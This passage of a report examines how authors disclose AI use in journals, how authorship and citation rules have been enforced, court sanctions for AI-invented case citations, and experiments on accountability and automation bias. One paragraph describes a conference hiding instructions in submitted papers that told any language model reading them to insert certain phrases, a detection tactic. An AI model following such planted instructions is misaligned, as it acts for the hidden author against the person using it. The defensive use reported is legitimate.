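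He and Bu also found that about 70% of journals had an AI policy by January 2025, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. AI text increased just as fast in those journals as in the rest. This is weak evidence that the policies failed, because a rule that allows AI use if authors disclose it gives them little reason to use it less. It is more worrying that only two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with policies. If those journals also publish about 70% of the papers, authors were no more likely to disclose AI use where a rule required it. There were just 76 disclosures, however, and He and Bu did not know when each policy began.

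### How far to trust the detectors

He and Bu's main method estimates the share of AI text in a large group of papers without identifying which papers contain it. It relies on AI systems using some adjectives more often than people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "intricate" appears in 1 of every 1,000 abstracts that people write and in 11 of every 1,000 that AI writes. If it appears in 2 of every 1,000 new abstracts, the best guess is that AI wrote 10% of them, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. He and Bu apply this calculation to all the adjectives together and choose the proportion that fits best.

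The method can misclassify formulaic technical prose, or prose by people writing in a second language, as AI-generated. It also cannot distinguish papers written by AI from those polished by it. Two other methods based on vocabulary gave very similar trends, but this agreement offers limited reassurance because all three would misclassify human writing if people began to use words typical of AI. The trend from ZeroGPT, an online detector, matched less closely.

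The cancer-journal study has the best check on false positives. Evanko and Di Natale ran the detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed, when almost any flag had to be a mistake, and it flagged 40 (0.22%). At that rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts it flagged in 2024 would be errors. An independent comparison of four detectors supports this. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text. Evanko and Di Natale could not tell generation from translation or editing either, so a flagged abstract might be a translation of an author's own words.

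False positives matter more when few papers contain AI text. Before AI tools became popular, the detector that Wolfrath and colleagues used flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles each month. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all 7,251 articles, about 73 of the 195 it flagged had no AI text to disclose. Excluding them would raise the disclosure rate from 3.1% to about 5%, which is still very low. The detector also missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed AI help with writing, perhaps because those articles fell below its threshold of 10% AI text.

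Sweeney's 90% is much harder to believe. NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) describes an analysis of thousands of biomedical papers. Pangram found an AI-written passage in 12.4% of those from 2025. Orthopaedic surgeons may use AI more than other researchers, but probably not seven times as much. Sweeney calls the estimates conservative and found most of the AI text in Results sections, suggesting that standardised reporting of numbers suits AI.

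Standardised reporting also produces false positives. Bohler, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Detectable AI-Generated Text in the Journal of Craniofacial Surgery*, ran ZeroGPT on 659 papers from 2014, years before anyone could have used a chatbot. It scored their Results sections as 19.8% AI-generated on average, compared with 24.1% for papers from 2024. If Sweeney's detector has a similar weakness, many of its flags are false. If only 12.4% of the 196 articles contained AI text, that would be about 24 articles, and the two that disclosed AI use would make the disclosure rate about one in 12. That is far higher than 1%, but still poor compliance, especially since all ten journals required disclosure.

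Ans and colleagues didn't use a detector, so they avoided false positives but don't know how many authors had something to disclose. Their 2.5% is also slightly too high, since at least four of the 51 statements they counted said that the authors had not used AI.

### Why so few authors disclose

Detector error could explain much of the gap in orthopaedics, but very little of it in the cancer journals. Those journals required authors to answer a question about AI at submission, and most of those who had used it apparently did not mention it.

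Some authors conceal their use of AI. Ans and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they would be willing to. Authors may worry that an editor will think less of their work, and experiments on trust give that worry some support. They may also have broken a journal's rules. Of the 84 journals with AI rules in *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals*, 38 prohibit authors from using AI to generate content, 22 allow it and 24 do not specify. Disclosing AI-generated content to one of the 38 could therefore mean admitting a violation. This risk is lower in neurology, where 77 of the 100 journals in *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* allow such content.

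Editors haven't entirely removed these worries. Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025), in *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, interviewed 18 editors, mostly from journals on health professions education. All described their journal as non-punitive, but one then admitted that colleagues had discussed a paper behind the scenes because its authors had used AI, and concluded that "we're talking out of both sides of our mouth".

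The editors also disagreed about what authors need to disclose. They expected authors to name the tool, state the task and accept responsibility, and none thought a spellchecker worth mentioning. But they were unsure at what point between checking spelling and writing a whole section AI use needs to be disclosed. One was unsure whether authors should disclose asking AI for a mock peer review, although such a review could change a paper's argument more than copyediting would.

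In *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, Matsubara (2026) tested a distinction made by the JAMA Network journals. Authors must disclose AI that they use to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but not AI that checks grammar and spelling. Matsubara, an obstetrician, asked a chatbot to edit a text and also to check its grammar and spelling, and got nearly identical revisions. Two authors could therefore publish nearly the same AI-revised paragraph, and only the one who had typed "edit" would have to disclose it. The comparison was informal, but the result will seem plausible to people who have asked a chatbot to check a paragraph.

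Matsubara also thinks authors may lose track of what AI contributed. An author who revises a paper 20 times, with AI suggesting changes at each stage, may remember the wording as their own. Others may remember AI's contribution but see no reason to mention it, just as they wouldn't mention using a search engine. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* that the editors of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* assume many, if not most, of their authors now use AI somewhere in their work. If so, a disclosure does little to distinguish one paper from another.

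Published disclosures may also be rare because some authors declare AI use to the journal but readers never see the declaration. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted answers to a compulsory question that 13 JAMA Network journals put to everyone who submitted a manuscript between September 2023 and May 2025. At *JAMA Network Open*, 4.1% declared AI use, but Wolfrath and colleagues found a published disclosure in only 0.2% of the same journal's articles. The comparison is rough, because Wolfrath and colleagues began their sample before ChatGPT and ignored AI used for code or figures, whereas Perlis and colleagues counted any declared use. Nearly half of the editors whom Lingard and colleagues interviewed did not know how their own submission system asked about AI, and most believed that peer reviewers could not see the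 answers.

Across the 13 JAMA Network journals, declarations of AI use rose from 1.6% of submissions in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025, and Matsubara cites about 6% for August to October 2025. The increase could mean that authors are becoming more honest or that more of them are using AI.

All of these explanations probably contribute, but the audits don't show how much each one does. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) considers it unlikely that deliberate concealment alone explains the orthopaedic figures, and points to false positives and inconsistent rules. That seems right. Unclear rules and routine use are plausible reasons for not disclosing light editing, which was the use declared in half of the cases at the JAMA Network journals. They are a weaker excuse for not disclosing that AI drafted the discussion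 section.

By November 2026, the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* required an AI statement in every published paper, and its editors have said there should be no penalty for using AI. Authors who used none now have to say so. Readers can therefore no longer mistake a missing statement for a "no", although an author could still falsely state that they used no AI.

### What a disclosure leaves out

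Most disclosures contain little information. The 51 that Ans and colleagues collected averaged 43 words, and 28 described the AI's use as editing. In one, the authors said they had used a translation and writing tool to "enhance this manuscript for methodology, clarity, and style". Enhancing the methodology could mean almost anything. Only 13 of the statements included a promise to take responsibility for the result, and none of those 13 was in a methods section. Ans and colleagues suspect that authors have learned that it is safe to name the tool and describe its use vaguely.

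One team wrote a much fuller statement. They said that ChatGPT had drafted the survey questions, sorted answers into themes and drafted parts of the introduction, results and discussion, but had not calculated any statistics. They also gave examples of their prompts and said they had corrected the themes. A reader who doubted a theme would know that a person had looked at it and whom to ask. The reader would also know that the questionnaire began as an AI draft, so if a question was missing, the AI might have left it out.

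Of the 29 journals with AI policies that Kelly and colleagues examined in spring 2026, 28 required disclosure, but only about half addressed the checking of AI-generated references, and 41% covered AI in data analysis. Kelly and colleagues suggest that every author sign an itemised list of possible uses, so that authors answer factual questions instead of judging what counts as "AI use". The surveys of honorary authorship suggest that this would reveal more AI use.

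Cwik (2026), in *Disclosure is not documentation*, proposes that when AI has affected the substance of a paper, authors should also keep a record of the task, the model, their inputs, how they used the output and how they verified it. They could keep confidential parts private. Cwik had not tested whether researchers would maintain such records, and there is reason to doubt it. In a study of eating-disorder researchers that Cwik cites, only about a third of those who used AI reported disclosing it, even though a disclosure takes one sentence.

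None of these audits measured whether authors checked undisclosed AI text less carefully than disclosed text. A researcher may thank ChatGPT in the acknowledgements without having read its output, or may read every sentence after AI corrects her grammar but not disclose that she used it. Evanko and Di Natale found that journals were more likely to reject manuscripts before peer review if they contained AI text. That could reflect careless work, weaker studies, or editors who dislike the style, and they did not compare authors who disclosed AI use with authors who didn't. A proper test would count the errors in both groups, for example by looking up every reference.

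All of these figures come from academic publishing, where anyone can download thousands of papers and compare them with a written rule. Most workplace risk assessments never leave the company, and often no rule requires them to mention AI. TRADESAFE's poll indicates how common AI drafting is in workplaces but not how often companies disclose it in the documents. A safety regulator would be better placed to find out. Gøtzsche and colleagues could count ghost authors because the ethics committees had required a protocol for every trial. A regulator that receives safety cases could similarly ask each company for its drafts and compare them with the names on the final version.

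## What happened when rules were enforced and when they were not

Authors rarely disclose AI use, even to journals that require it, and those who don't disclose it run little risk. Older rules about names and disclosure have longer enforcement records. Within months, one changed what drug companies did, while others went years without anyone being penalized. Comparing these rules suggests what it would take for a signature on a safety document to have consequences.

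### Ghostwriting bans without known penalties

In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended that academic medical centres ban staff from taking part in ghostwriting. *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States* (Lacasse and Leo, 2010) examined the published policies of the 50 centres ranked highest for research. Ten explicitly banned ghostwriting, although three did not define it. Another three banned it in practice, because they required every author to have contributed substantially and every substantial contributor to be listed as an author. Twenty-six had no published policy on authorship or ghostwriting.

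Some policies had gaps that allowed ghostwriting. Duke University's policy required authors to have made a substantial contribution but did not require them to name everyone else who had, so a professor who did real work on a paper could leave out the drug company's writer without breaking the rule. The *New York Times* had nevertheless reported that Duke banned ghostwriting.

Universities could also have punished ghostwriting under their existing rules on plagiarism or outside income. Lacasse and Leo wrote that if any had done so, it was not publicly known. Graduate students, however, could be expelled for handing in a term paper that someone else had written.

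*Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* (Stern and Lemmens, 2011) found no public sanctions against the established academics linked to ghostwritten papers, and suggested several reasons. Journals earn money by selling reprints to drug companies. Universities have to protect staff from unfair accusations, and the academics involved are often powerful and bring in grants. Punishing them might also draw attention to department heads who expect their names on papers as a courtesy. Medical licensing bodies are more used to handling bad treatment and financial fraud.

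Ghostwriting may have become less common anyway. A survey of six leading medical journals found honorary or ghost authors on 21% of articles from 2008, down from 29% in 1996. Only ghost authorship fell significantly, according to *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry, 2012). Lawsuits and bad publicity could explain some of the fall, but respondents could also have become more careful about what they admitted.

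### The proposal to treat guest authorship as fraud

Since the institutions would not act, Stern and Lemmens proposed suing the guest authors. Their argument begins with the form that many journals make authors sign:

1. The form asks each author to confirm that they meet the authorship criteria. A guest author who signs it makes a statement they know to be false.
2. The guest gains something valuable, such as a publication that helps them win promotion, grants or work as an expert witness.
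3. Other people lose. The journal prints a paper it would otherwise have rejected, and readers pay for it.
4. A knowingly false statement that gains something of value and causes harm is fraud.
5. Sending the statement by post or email makes it mail or wire fraud. Two such acts for the same drug within ten years could fall under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which lets victims claim three times their losses.
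6. The journal's readers can sue as a group. They need not have relied on the false statement themselves, as long as someone else did, such as the editors.

Under this theory it doesn't matter whether the paper is accurate, so the readers would not have to prove that a drug was dangerous. The weakness is that the loss is small. If a $100 subscription buys 100 articles, a ghostwritten one costs each subscriber $1, or $3 after damages are tripled. With 10,000 subscribers, the whole claim would be worth $30,000.

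Bosch and colleagues, one of whom was a practising lawyer, liked the theory but doubted that any law firm would take on so much work for so little money. They suggested adding guest authors as defendants in the injury lawsuits that patients already bring against manufacturers. Under a principle that American courts often consult, people who give out information to further their own interests can be liable for physical harm if they should have known that someone's safety depended on its accuracy. A guest author could not avoid liability by saying that the company had supplied the data summaries. Guest authors would also have to answer questions under oath, a stricter requirement than most universities have imposed on them.

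This principle seems to fit a hazard analysis even better than a journal article. The resin engineer who signed an AI-drafted analysis knew her colleagues' safety depended on it, whereas an academic might say that doctors should judge the article for themselves.

Another option is the False Claims Act, under which a whistleblower can sue on the US government's behalf and keep a share of the damages, usually 15–25%. In 2004 Pfizer paid $430 million to settle a case about marketing the drug gabapentin for unapproved uses. The allegations included paying doctors to put their names on ghostwritten articles. The whistleblower received $24.6 million, a much stronger incentive to come forward than a university misconduct policy provides.

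Stern and Lemmens separately proposed that a company's lawyers may commit "fraud on the court" if they cite its own ghostwritten article, and that a judge can cancel any judgment they won with it. This has happened at least once. In 1926 employees of Hartford-Empire wrote an article praising the company's glass-moulding method and got the president of a glassworkers' union to sign it. Hartford used the article to obtain a patent and then to win an appeal against a competitor. Years later, another lawsuit forced Hartford to disclose its files, which revealed who had written the article. Hartford argued that the article was accurate, but the US Supreme Court answered that "truth needs no disguise" and cancelled the judgment and the patent in 1944.

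### Whether courts have applied the theory

Bosch and colleagues knew of no case that had named a guest author as a defendant. Since then, no US court appears to have held a guest author liable on these theories.

The closest recent attempt at enforcement concerns Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in teenagers. A 2001 paper reported the drug was safe and effective. McHenry and Jureidini (2008), in *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting*, used evidence from litigation to argue that the paper was ghostwritten and that the trial had found harm and no benefit. In 2012 the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included allegations about the article, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journal did not attach a notice to the paper until 13 years after the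 settlement.

In August 2025 the lawyer George Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and its publisher under a consumer protection law in Washington, DC. He had bought copies of the article and argued that selling it was deceptive. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia (2026) dismissed the case without deciding whether the article was misleading. It found that Murgatroyd had no right to sue as someone testing a product, because he had bought the article for a book he was writing. It also found that a journal article is not a consumer good.

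The ruling leaves Stern and Lemmens's theory untested, because Murgatroyd did not sue the article's authors and the suit was not brought under RICO. But the judge was reluctant to treat an article as a product, which is discouraging for readers who want refunds.

The lawsuit failed, but soon after Murgatroyd filed it, the journal added an "expression of concern", a formal warning to readers, to the paper. Jon Jureidini, who had campaigned for a retraction for years, told Retraction Watch that the suit had probably prompted the notice (*Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). The journal that published the ghostwritten glyphosate review also acted only after outsiders demanded it.

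### Two rules on clinical trials

Clinical trials are a useful comparison because journals enforced one rule by rejecting papers, while a government agency was supposed to enforce another with fines.

In 2004 the ICMJE announced that its member journals would no longer publish trials missing from a public registry. A registry entry records what a trial set out to measure, which makes it harder for a company to hide a disappointing result or change the question afterwards. The rule applied to new trials from July 2005, and trials already under way had until September to register. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, reported that its entries rose from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%.

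A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results, usually within a year of finishing the main measurements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation, so a result that was a year late could cost over $3.6 million. In a 2020 study, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had reported on time for only 41% of 4,209 trials. The FDA sent warning letters and, from 2021, a few formal notices of noncompliance, but it had not imposed any fines by the end of 2024.

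The comparison is not entirely fair to the FDA, since posting results takes more work than registering a trial. The journals also had a penalty that was easier to use. An editor can reject an unregistered trial without an investigation or hearing and publish another paper instead, while the FDA has to build a case against a company that may contest it.

### Checking disclosures against company payments

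A disclosure rule is easier to enforce if someone else keeps a record of the same facts. Since 2014 the US government has run Open Payments, a public database in which drug and device companies report what they pay doctors. Anyone can compare these reports with the conflicts of interest a doctor declares in a paper.

In 2018 reporters from ProPublica and the *New York Times* found that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of a leading cancer hospital in New York, had failed in dozens of articles to disclose millions of dollars from companies. He resigned within days. His resignation doesn't show that disclosure improved in general, but the reporters found the omissions without a lawsuit or a leak.

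Open Payments records payments and does not show who drafted an article. The academics who signed Wyeth's articles apparently received no fee, so a search for payments might have missed them. Outsiders usually have no second record to consult for AI drafting.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have done far more than journals to punish people for unchecked AI text. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document filed in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and a lawyer who cites one has plainly not looked it up. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) traces the cases over such citations to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers cited nine decisions that did not exist.

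Rule 11 had little effect for decades. According to Rodriguez, courts initially punished lawyers only for acting in bad faith, and rarely did so in the rule's first 40 years. A 1983 amendment required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry and judges to penalise violations. Critics complained that the amendment discouraged lawyers from making new legal arguments, and since 1993 judges have been able to choose whether to penalise violations.

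The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) in *Johnson v. Dunn* shows how this works when several people work on the same document. William Cranford, a lawyer at Butler Snow, drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford reviewed the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. He told the court that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added and had not known these came from AI.

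The opposing lawyers reported the false citations eight days after the first motion, and the court confirmed the problem with its own searches. It publicly reprimanded Cranford, Reeves and the leader of their practice group, William Lunsford. It also removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. It did not sanction the firm or two other lawyers whose names had appeared on the motions, one of whom had been listed by mistake. Reeves had said that he alone was responsible and asked the court not to punish his colleagues.

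Cranford did roughly what the resin engineer did when she corrected valve numbers but left the cooling section unchanged. The difference is that anyone with a legal database could find what he had missed.

Judges vary in how they treat someone who signs at the last minute. In the Mississippi case *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, lawyers on both sides filed AI-invented citations. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that two local lawyers admitted signing the briefs without reviewing them. They had to pay $1,000 each, while their out-of-state colleagues, who had used the AI, had to pay $2,500 and $3,500 and could not appear in that district for two years. A Delaware judge was more lenient. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers at fault but fined only two,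 $3,000 each. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

In the Delaware decision, lack of time is a reason for a lighter penalty but not an excuse for signing. That might be fair to Dana Holt, the temporary manager who had one evening to approve a solvent assessment. It would be less helpful if employers learned that they could keep using signatories like her because a judge would give those signatories lighter penalties.

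### How many cases, and how large the penalties

The best-known count comes from a public database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). In October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters worldwide, 1,264 of them from 2026 (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*).

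Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries that month. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them, and lawyers were involved in 587. Of those 587, 158 recorded a payment of more than $1 and 116 recorded a professional sanction. At least 313, more than half, recorded neither. Some of these ended in a warning, and others in penalties such as the removal of a brief from the record.

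The median payment was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where lawyers deleted the false citations but left in the legal claims those citations were meant to support. The court called this a cover-up. Large totals usually include the other side's legal fees, while Rodriguez found that fines under Rule 11 ranged from $250 to $7,500. In Canada, a tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs. An expert told Law Times that this was the highest such figure in the country (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

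Honesty after an error is discovered can reduce the penalty. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In June another federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers for six months. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that their side had tried to pass off the errors as typos. Treating honesty more leniently is fairly close to the "just culture" that safety engineers want.

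### Whether the sanctions have reduced the problem

Vaquill's count of American cases involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. One would not expect this rise if sanctions had deterred most lawyers. The Alabama court concluded in 2025 that reprimands and modest fines were "insufficient deterrents" and therefore chose tougher penalties, but new cases continued to appear.

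Rising counts don't prove that sanctions have no effect, though. More lawyers use AI each year, so the share who file false citations could fall while the total rises. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings courts receive or how many errors courts miss. Opposing lawyers also have more reason to look for false citations, which could raise the count. In a California appeal, the court imposed a $10,000 sanction for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because that side's lawyers had not reported the citations, according to another ABA Journal article.

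Decisions also enter the database late. In December 2025 it held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it held 939 from before 2026, which means many older cases must have been added in between. This makes year-to-year growth hard to judge. The lawyer cases were on course to slightly more than double in 2026, after rising almost fifteenfold in 2025, but late additions could make the slowdown look larger than it is.

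Sanctions are probably a poor deterrent for people without lawyers, who make up most of the American entries. They have no licence to lose and may appear in court only once. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) adds that they often lack access to legal databases and don't know that AI can invent a case. A penalty cannot make them check their citations if they don't know they need to or have no way to do so.

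Lawyers can check, so the question for them is whether a small chance of a $3,000 payment outweighs the time they save. Rodriguez thinks it does not, and proposes changing Rule 11 in three ways:

- Judges would apply the same standard of reasonableness in every case. Some courts now require bad faith when a judge raises the problem without a request from the other side.
- Lawyers who cite invented cases would lose the 21-day period in which they can withdraw a filing and avoid a penalty.
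- Judges could more easily make them pay the other side's costs.

The second change would give a lawyer who finds an invented case in their own filing less reason to withdraw it quickly, even though the appeals courts have been trying to encourage quick withdrawals.

### Conferences and preprint servers

In 2026 some academic gatekeepers also began to impose penalties. In March the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest AI conferences, rejected 497 papers because an author nominated as a reviewer for each had used a language model to write reviews after agreeing not to. The organisers caught these reviewers by hiding instructions in the papers under review that told a model to include certain phrases. The method produces strong evidence, but it catches only people who paste a whole paper into a chatbot and copy out the answer. The penalty also fell on co-authors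 who had done nothing wrong.

In May the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear proof that nobody checked the AI's output, such as invented references. The rule does not penalize authors who use AI carefully, so arXiv does not need to guess how much of a paper AI wrote. It is too early to tell whether authors have become more careful.

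### What separates the rules that had an effect

The rules differ in four ways that seem to matter: whether a gatekeeper can refuse the work, whether outsiders can see a violation, whether a particular person or firm is accountable for it, and whether anyone imposes the penalty.

| Rule | Gatekeeper | Can outsiders see a violation? | Who answers | Penalty used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
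| University bans on ghostwriting | Journals, but they seldom knew | Rarely, without a lawsuit | The guest author, in theory | None known | Fewer ghost authors by 2008, for unclear reasons |
| Registration of trials | Journals | Yes, in a public registry | The sponsor or researcher | Yes, rejection | Registrations up 73% in five months |
| Reporting of trial results | None | Yes, in the same registry | The sponsor or researcher | No fines by the end of 2024 | 41% reported on time |
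| Ban on invented citations | Judges | Yes, by looking them up | The person who signed | Yes, but unevenly | Many people punished, cases still rising |
| Disclosure of AI use in journals | Editors | Seldom with certainty | The authors | Rarely | Few disclose |

The law on trial results suggests that a severe penalty does little if nobody expects it to be enforced. Journals checked for a trial's registration number before publishing, and their success suggests that a mild penalty can work well if it is nearly certain and comes before the person gets what they want. Courts have most of the same advantages as journals, but a judge usually discovers an invented citation after accepting the filing. A court clerk could instead refuse a brief until someone has confirmed that every case in it exists.

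Even that check would miss a common error, citing a real case for a claim it does not support. This happened in 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir cites. A person has to read the case and understand the argument to find the error. A hazard missing from a safety analysis is even harder to find, because there is nothing to look up.

Automated checkers may not solve this. Demir gave ten AI models passages from court opinions and asked which of several legal holdings each cited case stood for. The right answer to 1,670 of the 5,314 questions was "none of these". Six general language models, run at low reasoning settings, chose a holding anyway in 38–86% of those questions. The most cautious of four specialised models did so in 30%, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the questions that had one. A regulator using a similar tool on the resin analysis could probably catch an invented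 reference, but might still accept the backup pump as the answer to a loss of cooling.

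## Experiments on whether accountability makes people check

Automated checkers would probably miss a hazard that is absent from a safety analysis, so a person has to notice it. Sign-off rules are meant to ensure this by making someone accountable for the document. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people make better judgements when they expect to answer for them. More recently, researchers have measured how well professionals check AI-written work.

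### Accountability and automated aids

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to report. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. An automated aid prompted them when something needed a response, but it missed some events and gave some instructions that the gauges contradicted.

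Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who were not accountable for anything. Those who had to justify only their response times or their tracking of the target did no better than the unaccountable students. People seem to check what they expect to be asked about. An employer that asks only whether the hazard analysis arrived on time is holding the engineer accountable for speed.

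*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with the same kind of task that shows roughly how much error there was to reduce. It had 80 students, half of whom had the aid. The aid gave no prompt on six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had to watch the gauges themselves. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

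The students who had the aid failed to check even though they underestimated how often it was right, thinking it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. They still got more of the 100 events right than the students without it (89 against 84), so the aid helped on average, but it did harm on the events it missed. The reader of an AI-drafted analysis that never mentions what powers the backup pump is in much the same position as these students.

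Skitka and her colleagues also tested two-person crews, who missed events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. This is discouraging for rules that add a co-signatory, at least if both people start from the same AI output. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of events they missed.

The results for professionals are less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and made some of them accountable for how they used the automation. This had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this was a correlation found afterwards, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. An experimenter's questions may also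 add little for someone whose job already involves inspections and licence checks. If so, a sign-off form might affect novices more than experts.

Accountability did help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, a study by Shah and Bliss (2017). Fifty-two undergraduates identified enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, but only among students who were not held accountable. Accountable students apparently stopped relying on it so heavily.

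### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research on judgement and found that accountability can improve thinking, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience:

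- whose views they don't know;
- that cares about accuracy;
- that cares about how they reached the judgement, more than about which conclusion they reached;
- that is reasonably well informed;
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

This is a demanding list. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

An earlier experiment shows what happens when some of these conditions are missing. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to defend their views to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half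 afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity, from flat assertion to an attempt to weigh competing considerations.

The three patterns that Tetlock and his co-authors had predicted all appeared. Each has a likely counterpart at the resin plant.

| Situation in the experiment | How people responded | Possible counterpart at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| They knew the listener's views | They moved their own views towards them | The engineer knows her manager wants to start the reactor on Monday |
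| They did not know the listener's views and had not yet taken a position | They considered more sides of the issue and anticipated objections | She expects an independent assessor to question her and writes notes before deciding |
| They had already taken a position | They mostly looked for reasons why they were right | An inspector asks about the cooling section after she has signed |

All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to defend their views, yet some still became defensive. So warning a signatory that an inquiry may follow is not enough. It also matters when she does her thinking. A rule could require the engineer to write down her doubts before she gives an opinion on the draft, because afterwards she has a position to protect.

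These were political opinions, which have no correct answer, and complex thinking isn't always accurate. But people also conform at work. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with staff from real advertising agencies as participants. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

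### Asking about the method or the result

An organisation can judge people by how they did the work or by how it turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory studies mostly favour judging the process. People who expect questions about their method search for information more thoroughly and are less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. Outcomes are a particularly poor basis for judging a hazard analysis, because serious accidents are rare. The resin plant could run for 20 years without a serious accident despite a bad analysis, and the analyst would look as competent as one who had done the work well.

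Patil and colleagues doubt that the advantage of process accountability in the laboratory carries over fully to real organisations. Participants usually didn't know which methods the questioner considered good, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. In most companies, employees can defend themselves by showing that they followed the company's procedure, even if it is inadequate. The studies may also have treated the two groups differently, inviting the process group to a friendly interview while just giving the outcome group a score. Even small changes in wording, such as replacing "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain", can change how people react.

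Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe a problem among intelligence analysts that applies to any kind of accountability. An analyst who fears missing a country's nuclear weapons programme can raise the alarm more readily. This produces fewer misses and more false alarms, but the analyst is no better at telling which countries are building weapons. Accountability improves the analysis only if it changes what people look at or how they reason about it.

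A frightened engineer could do the same thing by adding 200 remote hazards to the resin analysis. She would be harder to blame, but the longer document would make it easier for the plant's operators to overlook the cooling system. Opening the electrical drawings instead would give her new information.

### Doctors editing AI drafts

The experiment that most resembles a hurried sign-off comes from primary care, where AI systems draft replies to patients' messages and doctors edit and send them. Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) gave 20 primary-care doctors a simulated inbox in which four of the AI drafts contained planted errors. Only one doctor dealt with all four. Depending on the draft, 35–45% of the doctors sent the faulty reply unedited.

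In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, twenty doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients. The errors included false statements and harmful omissions. The doctors were qualified to spot them and free to rewrite the drafts. The sample is small, though, and the result does not show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves.

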